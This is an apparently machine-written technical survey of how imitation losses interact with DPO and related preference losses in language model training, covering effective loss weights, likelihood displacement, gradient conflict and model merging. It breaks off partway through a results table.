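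To compare two recipes, a reader can calculate the real weight as follows.

1. Write down each loss's coefficient on the log-probability of the chosen answer, including any λ. At the start of training, this is w for imitation and β/2 for DPO.
2. If a loss averages over tokens, divide its coefficient by the length of the answer.
3. If the code averages over a mixed batch, multiply each coefficient by the share of the batch that its examples fill.
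4. Divide the imitation coefficient by the DPO coefficient.
5. For a later point in training, replace the 1/2 in DPO's coefficient with the pair's current weight.

The last step can change the answer greatly. Ye Yuan (2026, not the Yuan behind HyPO) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* with w = 0.5 and β = 0.5. Both losses were averaged over tokens, so the length cancels and the real weight starts at 2. That is a hundred times the figure for the 1,000-token game, although the written weight is half as large. As DPO's weight on a pair fades, the real weight in this recipe grows as 1 + e^m, where m is β times the gain in the per-token margin over the reference. It is about 21 at m = 3 and 1,100 at m = 7, roughly the average m that Yuan's runs reached. With a constant w, imitation therefore has a growing share of the influence on pairs that DPO has already learned.

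Equal coefficients do not guarantee equal gradients, because DPO also pushes down the probability of the rejected answer, which may partly cancel the upward push on the chosen answer where the two overlap. Computing each loss's gradient separately on the same batch allows a direct comparison.

### A measured sweep

To check whether a plain imitation term could replace HyPO, Yuan and colleagues added an imitation loss on the chosen answers to DPO, with weights of w = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They used the same Llama-3-8B starting model as before. A weight of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.

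| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO + 0.03 × imitation | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, without its additions | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain from imitation is small and does not appear in the raw win rate. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the weight on the same benchmark they report. They give scores only for the best weight, so readers can't tell how much worse a weight of 0.3 or 0.5 would do.

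They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted imitation loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they did not want imitation to dominate. The code almost certainly averages the imitation loss over tokens, although the formula in the appendix shows the log-probability of the full answer. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted imitation loss must have been about 1.4. That is a plausible loss per token, but the total for a 300-token answer would be in the hundreds.

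Losses of equal size can also pull with different strengths. β was 0.01 in what appears to be the same DPO run. With that value and a 300-token answer, the real weight is about 0.33 at w = 0.5 and 0.02 at w = 0.03. Imitation therefore pulled on the chosen answer less than DPO did even at w = 0.5, the top of the range, and was about fifty times weaker at w = 0.03, the best setting. The F/S example also used w = 0.03, but this is a coincidence. That example had a different β, no token averaging, and an imitation loss that opposed the raters.

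### Weights in published recipes

Open recipes often add an imitation term, for different purposes. Meta's developers used one when they trained Llama 3 on human preferences (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the chosen answers from losing probability, a known side effect of DPO. They also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss because they suspected that tokens common to both answers disrupted training by pushing the same probabilities both up and down.

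*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a short DPO stage meant to stop a model from calling tools it hasn't been given. Correctness and tool use determined the preference labels, and the stage added a small imitation loss and a small KL penalty to limit other changes. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a model that judges other models' answers. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1, along with different learning rates, and kept 1. For image generation, *OSPO* (2025) adds an imitation loss on the preferred image because the preference loss alone did not enforce the shape and layout of objects.

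| Recipe | Preference loss | Written w |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, best setting | DPO | 0.03 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | DPO | 0.2 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | DPO | 0.2 |
| Yuan (*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*) | DPO averaged over tokens | 0.5 |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | DPO | 1 |
| Tajwar and colleagues | DPO over several turns | 1 |
| *OSPO* | a variant of SimPO | 2 |

Even in this sample, the written weights differ by a factor of almost 70, and the real weights may differ by much more. With β = 0.1 and 300-token answers, a written weight of 0.2 amounts to a real weight of 4 if the imitation loss sums over tokens, and 0.013 if it averages over them. Copying a coefficient from a paper without also copying its code is therefore risky.

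These weights are also little help in predicting whether demonstrations or raters will prevail, because the imitation loss usually copies answers that the preference data already favour. In the F/S example, suppose the imitation loss copies the chosen answer from each vote. Three quarters of those are S, so its slope becomes σ(z) − 0.75. At β = 0.1 and w = 1, the model now settles at 77% S instead of 12%. The weight hasn't changed, but the imitation loss now favours S instead of F. It still restrains DPO, which alone would reach 99.98% S, but it now keeps the model close to the raters' own rate of 75%.

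### InstructGPT and the web text

In InstructGPT, the added imitation loss trained the model on web text, which the preference data did not contain. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied its gradient by 27.8 and set the KL coefficient β to 0.02. The scores below are for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading-comprehension tests.

| Model | SQuADv2 (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
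|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| Demonstrations only | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no web text | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with web text | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

The web text restored nearly all of the lost performance on these tests. It helped less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 13.1 without the web text and 15.2 with it. Most of the decline from GPT-3 was already present after training on demonstrations, so a preference stage that only avoided further harm could not have reversed it.

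The researchers varied the coefficient on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more restored the lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values lowered the reward model's score, but human ratings hardly changed. The recovery also depended on training length. When the researchers trained for twice as long, scores on both tests started above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below.

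They also tried dropping the web text and instead strengthening the KL penalty, measured against the original GPT-3 model. Even a KL coefficient of 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore the two test scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. Human ratings were best with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

A plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. It can keep those answers close to GPT-3's while the model gets worse at other tasks, such as reading comprehension or translating French. Training on web text exercises abilities that customers' prompts seldom require. It also conflicts less with the raters' preferences than the penalty does, because the two kinds of data mostly concern different prompts, which may be why such a large coefficient did little harm to human ratings.

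### When the two sources pull apart

A direct test of the F/S calculation would use demonstrations in one style and preference labels that favor another on the same prompts, and would vary w and β. None of the recipes above does this. A few other training runs show parts of the conflict, though their data wasn't designed to make the two signals disagree.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports experiments that combined SFT and DPO losses on UltraFeedback, and others that split the two kinds of training into four alternating segments. Performance dropped significantly each time training returned from DPO to SFT, and the researchers concluded that the objectives were "inherently conflicting" in their setting. Alternation is weak evidence about a weighted sum, because each stage trains on one loss alone for a while and can undo the previous stage even when some single model would satisfy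 both.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a stronger case of opposition, in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. Its developers tried three times to teach it to refuse, using DPO as a separate stage, and failed each time. In one attempt, nearly every pair improved on the reference, yet the model's written answers did not change, even on its training prompts. The developers blame the model's strong prior tendency to comply, together with the small dataset. They logged a reward margin of 1.0, which at β = 0.1 would mean that the chosen refusals had gained ten nats on the rejected answers, but many pairs start with a much larger gap than that. The developers also point out that a gain on two fixed texts does not guarantee that the model will *begin* its answer with a refusal.

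The study by Ye Yuan gives the clearest numbers, for a conflict between tasks. Its starting model had learned from 862 demonstrations about company filings, some of which had a bare label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE as the right answer. The preference stage used 647 synthetic pairs. In 447 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its figures and dates. The other 200 rewarded choosing the right tool. No pair involved the labels, and the imitation loss applied only to the chosen answers, so neither loss protected what the demonstrations had taught about labels.

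Over eight runs with different random seeds, accuracy on the label task fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Accuracy at writing tool calls, which the pairs did cover, fell by 3.5 points. Most of the drop on the label task happened early, while the average margin (β times the gain over the reference) grew from 1 to 3.

A task can be left out of the pairs and still lose little accuracy. A third task, extracting a company's ticker, section and filing date from a passage, had no pairs either, but its accuracy fell by only 0.55 points. Yuan suggests that the harm depends on how much a task's format differs from the long answers that the pairs reward, but did not measure that difference. The extraction task also shared companies and sections with the preference data, which may also explain the small drop. The study had no run without the imitation loss, so we can't tell whether imitating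 the long answers reduced the damage or added to it. A run that put the label demonstrations into the imitation loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did with web text, would test whether the solution is to change the weight or the text being imitated.

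## Preference losses that lower the probability of the preferred answer

DPO tends to make the chosen answers less likely, which Meta's developers tried to counter in Llama 3. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, which can grow while both lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. In an experiment in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO training on Anthropic's comparisons lowered the log-probabilities of chosen answers by 11.90 nats and of rejected answers by 26.35 nats in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The margin grew by more than 14 nats, but the chosen answers became about 150,000 times less likely.

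Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for training that reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. This can happen because a real prompt has many other possible answers, which can gain the probability that the chosen answer loses. It can't happen in the F/S example, where one answer gains whatever the other loses.

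Many recipes first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers, so displacement can directly undo what the model learned by imitation. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the chosen one-word answers to statements they could agree or disagree with, then ran DPO on a single prompt with "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained the most probability were variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space, so little of the meaning was lost.

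### How one answer's gradient moves the other

Hui Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint fall with a short calculation. (They are not the group behind HyPO.) Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g_r for that of the rejected answer's. One DPO step on the pair changes the parameters by C(g_c − g_r), where C is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight. To first order, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

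change in log π(chosen) ≈ C (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

The difference between the two is C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step never shrinks the margin. The chosen answer nevertheless loses probability when

g_c·g_r > ‖g_c‖²

and the rejected answer must then lose even more. Hui Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives an equivalent condition: the cosine between them must exceed ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖. Both answers therefore fall when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently longer. With lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the chosen answer changes by −0.2C and the rejected one by −2.8C. With a cosine of 0.4, the chosen answer gains 0.2C.

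If the chosen answer has the larger gradient, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers can rise instead. Hui Yuan and colleagues saw this in a run with Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries. They point out that raising the probability of rejected answers would be dangerous if those answers were unsafe.

The reference model and β affect only C, so on a single pair they change how fast the probability moves but not its initial direction. Earlier imitation can matter more, because an answer's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. If the model has learned a demonstration almost perfectly, a slight overlap with the rejected answer's gradient is enough to lower the demonstration's probability. Displacement doesn't require heavy SFT, though, since Razin and colleagues also saw it in models that had skipped SFT.

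The preferred answer's probability may rise before it falls. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), its log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. A likely reason is that the rejected answer's gradient grows as the answer becomes less probable.

### Which pairs are affected

In one example, the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected answer differs only in beginning with "Negative". The two first words compete for the same position, so raising the probability of one helps lower that of the other. DPO also pushes the probability of each remaining word up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. Because these words are identical and their contexts are so similar, the two pushes act on nearly the same parameters. In a simplified model, Hui Yuan and colleagues show that the downward push is stronger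 if the model assigns these words lower probability after "Negative" than after "Positive". In the chosen answer, the probability of "Positive" then rises while that of every shared word after it falls.

The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when answers were one word long, but less likely when both answers shared an ending, and a longer ending led to a larger fall. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some shared words were almost parallel. In the runs with shared endings, both answers became less likely even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a joint fall. The researchers suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose, so the condition is better at explaining the pattern than at predicting a particular run.

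Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when both answers are single words. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. They explain this using the vectors that represent tokens in the output layer. Training on the pair moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, presumably including their negative sense, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes". The one-word result of Hui Yuan and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only the last layer changes.

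For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token. With H_c and H_r for the two sums, their similarity score is

H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, but uses hidden states in place of gradients. Researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by the score, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained three models on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Earlier researchers had proposed that the number of edits separating the two answers was the cause, but it barely predicted the change in probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one.

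Pushing an answer down also affects answers that appear in no preference pair. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the third. The step also raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. After a step of size 1, the split is about 96%, 4% and 0.2%, so the second word has lost about half its probability even though training didn't target it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* calls this the *squeezing effect*, and in its Pythia run the likeliest output gained 5.85 nats while almost everything else fell. A chosen word at the same position would cancel the effect on the other words, but this stops working once the two answers diverge, because the rejected answer then continues through contexts that the chosen one never reaches.

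### What the loss leaves open

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three answers.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| One possible result of DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| DPO with imitation of a | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. Since the reference gives both the same probability, the DPO loss is

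log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

The preference loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0, for any positive π(a). A model that splits its answers evenly between a and c therefore has zero loss, although its average reward has dropped from 0.675 to 0.5. Adding −w log π(a) with any positive w makes π(a) = 1 the only minimum, because the added term is lowest there.

The example shows an outcome the loss permits, but training does not necessarily lead there. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave c alone, so nearly all the probability would end up on a. In a real network the answers share parameters, so training on a and b can also move probability to c.

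Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss only weakly constrains unseen answers. The same loss can be derived from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on answers in the dataset. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset, the optimum of this objective gives every dataset answer at most 1/e (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model.

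*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another argument that the fall in the chosen answers' probability is inevitable. If SFT has reproduced the distribution of chosen answers exactly, the imitation loss is already at its minimum, so any change to the model's distribution raises it. Equivalently, the average of log π − log π_ref over those answers is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But real SFT is never that exact, and the low-scoring groups in Razin and colleagues' experiment show that DPO can raise the probability of chosen answers.

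### Imitation as caution about unseen answers

Zhihan Liu and colleagues also justify the imitation term in theory. The comparisons say nothing about c, so a reward model fitted to them might overrate it. Their solution is to choose the model π that does best against a hostile choice of reward r:

max over π, min over r: η × [average r under π − average r under a baseline − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + misfit of r to the comparisons

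The adversary chooses a reward that makes π score poorly relative to the baseline, but it is penalized for contradicting the data. If π often writes c, the adversary can give c a terrible reward without penalty. If π and the baseline both write a, lowering the reward of a hurts both equally. The safest policy therefore produces answers that the data support.

The result has a simple form. Under technical conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and minimum can change places. The best π for a fixed r is then the ideal model from DPO's derivation, and substituting its formula for the reward leaves

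L_DPO + ηβ × (−average log π of the baseline's answers)

When the chosen answers are the baseline, the second term is the ordinary imitation loss, with w = ηβ. The method is called *regularized preference optimization* (RPO).

RPO's guarantee depends on coverage. For any reward model under consideration, its error when comparing the target policy with the baseline must be at most a fixed multiple of its typical error on the dataset's pairs. RPO's shortfall against any such target then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The data needn't cover bad answers, but if c were in fact excellent, the theorem would not guarantee that RPO finds it. The bound may also be very loose, since it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to R = 5.

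Zhihan Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mostly machine-labelled preferences, with η = 0.005. RPO kept the probability of the chosen answers clearly higher than DPO did, but the gains in quality were small. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's answers beat DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from only 150 comparisons and could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

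### What each remedy does to the gradient

Most of the proposed losses change the parameters in the direction d_c g_c − d_r g_r, where d_c is the pull on the chosen answer and d_r the push against the rejected one. Hui Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen answer then rises if

g_c·g_r < (d_c/d_r) ‖g_c‖²

In DPO the two coefficients, d_c and d_r, are equal. A remedy can raise d_c, lower d_r, or do both. In the table, s is the pair's weight in the update, and r_c and r_r are β times the gain in log-probability over the reference model for the preferred and rejected answers. The function k(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) is largest at x = 0.

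| Loss | d_c | d_r |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βs | βs |
| DPO + imitation of the chosen answer | βs + w | βs |
| DPO-Positive, chosen answer below its reference level | (β + λ)s | βs |
| ORPO | 1 + λδ/(1 − P_c) | λδ/(1 − P_r) |
| APO-zero | βk(r_c) | βk(r_r) |
| APO-down | βk(r_c − r_r) − βk(r_c) | βk(r_c − r_r) |

An imitation term makes d_c/d_r equal to one plus the real weight, so a real weight of 0.02 hardly changes the condition. When Hui Yuan and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries, every loss with an explicit term for the chosen answer raised that answer's log-probability.

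*DPO-Positive* (Pal and colleagues) adds a penalty, scaled by λ, to the DPO loss only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its reference value. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it also keeps the gradient weight s from fading while that probability is too low. An imitation term, by contrast, keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up however high it already is.

*ORPO*, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, has no reference model and replaces the separate SFT and preference stages with one. It adds to the imitation loss a small penalty based on odds:

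L_ORPO = L_imitation − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)), with odds = P/(1 − P)

Here P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and both gradients are per-token averages. The factor δ is 1/2 when the two answers have equal odds and shrinks as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. With λ = 0.1 and both values of P at 0.4, d_c is about 13 times d_r, so ORPO is mostly imitation.

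In a run with OPT-350M on Anthropic's comparisons, ORPO raised the probability of the chosen answers about as much as plain SFT did, while lowering that of the rejected ones. A reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's in 42% of comparisons for a 125-million-parameter model, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues also found that ORPO's answers to the same prompt varied less than DPO's. Their comparisons with larger models are harder to interpret, because their own Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO produced output that they couldn't evaluate.

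The last two rows are the anchored losses from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). APO-zero pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and each push weakens as that answer moves away from the reference. At r_c = −2 and r_r = −4, the upward push is about six times the downward push. APO-down is designed to lower the probability of both answers. Its d_c starts at zero and becomes negative as the margin grows. These coefficients set the direction of each push, but entanglement can still affect where an answer's probability ends up.

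Hui Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm. To first order, this prevents the chosen answer's probability from falling and the rejected answer's from rising. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens, so a fix that targets those tokens may also help. Adding the paper's regularization term to DPO kept the likelihood of the chosen answers about the same throughout training.

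### When the fall does harm

Lowering the chosen answer's probability is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, and it can be useful if the model already writes better ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of answer pairs that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled or revised, then tested it on hard questions with known answers. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

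| Source of the chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| The model's own answers, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 | −0.9 |

Lowering the probability of the chosen answers worked best when those answers were poor, and raising it worked best when they were good. But quality wasn't the only factor. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote new chosen answers from scratch, training with APO-zero lowered the score by 2.7 points, while SFT raised it by 0.5. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think such pairs differ in too many irrelevant ways, which a preference loss exploits.

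The clearest harm is a drop in refusals of unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal to favour another. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though the training aimed only to teach refusal. Adding an imitation term on the chosen answers prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than the imitation term did.

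*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several researchers found that DPO weakened mathematical reasoning, and suggests that displacement matters in mathematics because few answers are correct. Chat prompts, by contrast, usually have many good answers.

Longer training can turn a mild fall in the preferred answer's probability into a serious one. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries. Its win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three. Their own loss, *SquaredPO*, increases β for an answer as it loses probability, and the model trained with it kept a win rate near 51%. After one pass, SquaredPO had reduced the fall but did no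 better than DPO on general benchmarks.

A similar problem can occur with a verifiable reward. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that search for answers to factual questions and are trained with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question. Long, improbable wrong attempts, including one that drifted into nonsense, can dominate the gradient and lower the probability of correct attempts too.

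For general chat, a drop in the preferred answer's probability seems a poor reason by itself to abandon DPO. SimPO lowered the average log-probability of both the preferred and rejected answers in Hui Yuan and colleagues' runs, yet it beat DPO in Meng and colleagues' comparisons. Ye Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple comparisons.

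### Which answers the imitation term copies

As the F/S example showed, imitating the chosen answers supports the preference, but the two losses can still conflict over a single step. The dot product of their gradients is βs(‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r), which is negative exactly when DPO lowers the chosen answer. In that case, an imitation step raises the rejected answer more than the chosen one. Hong and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained OPT-350M on chosen answers alone and the rejected answers also became more likely. The imitation term therefore needs the preference loss to hold the rejected answer down.

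A separate set of demonstrations may contain the answer that raters rejected. Suppose the demonstrations in the three-answer example show b. Imitation still drives the probability of c to zero, because moving probability from c to b lowers the imitation loss. But it now favors b over a, the opposite of the raters' preference. At β = 0.1, the model settles at 89% a when w = 0.05, 50% when w = 0.1 and 6% when w = 1. If the demonstrations showed a, it would reach 100% a at all three weights.

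## The size and direction of the two gradients

When a trainer adds an imitation loss to a preference loss, every update follows the weighted sum of the two losses' gradients. The update's effect on the preference loss depends on the length of each gradient and the angle between them.

### When a joint step raises a loss

Write g_P for the gradient of the preference loss and g_I for that of the imitation loss. One step on the weighted sum moves the parameters by −η(g_P + w g_I). To first order, the preference loss changes by the dot product of this step with g_P:

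change in L_preference ≈ −η ‖g_P‖ (‖g_P‖ + w ‖g_I‖ cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The preference loss therefore rises when

w ‖g_I‖ cos φ < −‖g_P‖

Suppose w is 1 and the imitation gradient is 30 times as long as the preference gradient. A cosine of −0.034, an angle of about 92 degrees, is then enough to make the preference loss rise. At a cosine of −0.1, the preference loss rises twice as fast as it would have fallen without the imitation term, while the imitation loss falls at 99.7% of its speed without the preference term. The difference in length also magnifies agreement, so at a cosine of +0.1 the preference loss falls four times as fast as it would alone.

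The imitation loss could rise in this example only if the cosine were below −30, which is impossible. In general, a small enough step can raise only the loss with the shorter weighted gradient.

In the F/S example, the model has a single free quantity, so the cosine between the two gradients is always +1 or −1. When they point in opposite directions, the larger one sets the direction of the update. The first step follows the preference gradient because the imitation gradient starts at zero. At β = 0.1 and w = 1, the two gradients balance when the share of S reaches 12%, and above that share the imitation gradient is larger. The ratio of gradient sizes at one point in training is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the run.

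The condition also leaves out curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the step's length. A step 30 times as long has 900 times the curvature effect. A long imitation gradient can therefore raise the preference loss even when it is at a right angle to the preference gradient, if the learning rate is suitable only for the shorter gradient.

### What Adam and clipping change

Most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by η m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying a single loss by 30 multiplies both m and √v by 30, so the updates hardly change. When two losses are added, however, they share the same v, and the larger gradient still supplies most of m. To even out their sizes, the trainer has to rescale a gradient before adding it. *GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues,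 2026) rescaled the reward gradient this way when testing several existing methods of combining imitation with a verifiable reward.

Adam can also turn a helpful step into a harmful one, because it rescales each parameter separately. Suppose two parameters have a preference gradient of (1, 1.2) and a weighted imitation gradient of (10, −8). The dot product is +0.4, so the two losses agree slightly, and a plain gradient step lowers both. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the summed gradient, (11, −6.8), so it moves both parameters by the same amount. Per unit of step size, the first parameter's move lowers the preference loss by 1 and the second's raises it by 1.2, so the preference loss rises overall. The cosine between the raw gradients can therefore have the wrong sign for the update Adam makes.

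Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a cap, often 1. Clipping the sum of the two gradients leaves its direction and the condition above unchanged, but a long imitation gradient causes the preference step to shrink too. For example, a preference gradient of length 0.5 is below a cap of 1, but if a perpendicular imitation gradient of length 15 is added to it, clipping removes 93% of the preference gradient's effect under plain gradient descent. This shrinkage matters less under Adam, because a constant shrinkage cancels out of m/√v. Clipping each gradient separately before adding them would reduce the ratio of the imitation gradient's length to the preference gradient's from 30 to 2 in this example.

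### Where a gap in size comes from

Imitation and reinforcement learning both use the gradient of an answer's log-probability, but multiply it by different coefficients. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) points out that imitation implicitly gives every demonstration a coefficient of 1. Reinforcement learning uses the *advantage*, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the expected reward for that prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method for verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

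At β = 0.1, DPO's coefficients start at 0.05 for the chosen answer and −0.05 for the rejected one. If the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities are equally long and at right angles, imitating the chosen answer with w = 1 gives a gradient 14 times as long as DPO's. If those gradients are equally long but have a cosine of 0.78 between them, because the answers are more alike, the ratio is 30. A gap of that size is therefore plausible in preference training when both losses sum over tokens.

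*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives both methods from a single objective that rewards success and closeness to a set of demonstrations. It concludes that a trainer can optimize them together "without intrinsic conflict". But any weighted sum of losses is a single objective, and the gradients of its terms can still point in opposite directions, as they do for F and S.

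### Imitation compared with a verifiable reward

*Decouple before Integration* (Chaohao Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made the most detailed comparison. It used two released models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Both were trained on mathematics problems from the same collection. Subtracting the base model's parameters from each trained model's parameters gives its *task vector*, the total change that training made.

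The SFT vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning vector, and the two had opposite signs for 44.91% of the parameters. The researchers call this "severe sign interference" and suggest that it helps explain conflicts in joint training.

But a task vector is the result of a whole run, and under Adam its length depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. The researchers trained their own source models with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, a 50-fold difference. If the released 7B models had similar settings, the learning rates alone could account for the gap. The factor of 30 is therefore not a measured ratio of gradients, and it can't be used directly in the condition for a joint step.

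Opposite signs in 44.91% of entries is less conflict than chance would produce, since two unrelated random vectors have opposite signs in half of their entries. If the paired entries followed a two-dimensional bell curve, 44.91% would correspond to a cosine of about +0.16. The figure may also be below half because reinforcement learning left some parameters unchanged. If 10% had no change and the rest split evenly, 45% would have opposite signs. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 series of post-trained models and likewise found weak alignment between SFT and reinforcement learning updates made independently from the same base.

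The share of entries with opposite signs is also a crude measure because it counts tiny changes as much as large ones. The vectors (3, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1) have opposite signs in two of their three entries, but their cosine similarity is +0.64.

Chaohao Yuan and colleagues also report a "gradient conflict ratio" over the first 100 steps of joint training. It averaged 0.505, and ten-step averages ranged from 0.499 to 0.513. The paper doesn't define the ratio, but it is probably the share of parameters whose two gradients have opposite signs, which would also be 0.5 by chance. It can't be the share of steps with a negative cosine, because ten-step averages would then be multiples of 0.1.

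A ratio of opposite signs near one half doesn't show whether joint training is safe, because that also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cosine of −0.034 corresponds to opposite signs in 51.1% of parameters, which is within the reported range. If the imitation gradient really were 30 times as long as the preference gradient, the reward loss could rise even at that ratio.

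### Merging the two models

The researchers' remedy, *Decoupled Test-time Synthesis* (DoTS), avoids joint training and adds the two finished task vectors to the base model.

1. Keep the largest 30% of the entries in each task vector, set the rest to zero, and rescale the vector to its original length.
2. Choose 64 questions, without their answers, on which the two models are fairly consistent from one attempt to the next.
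3. Try 100 pairs of coefficients between 0 and 2, and pick a pair that makes the merged model's answers consistent without making its text improbable.

The scores below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0% |
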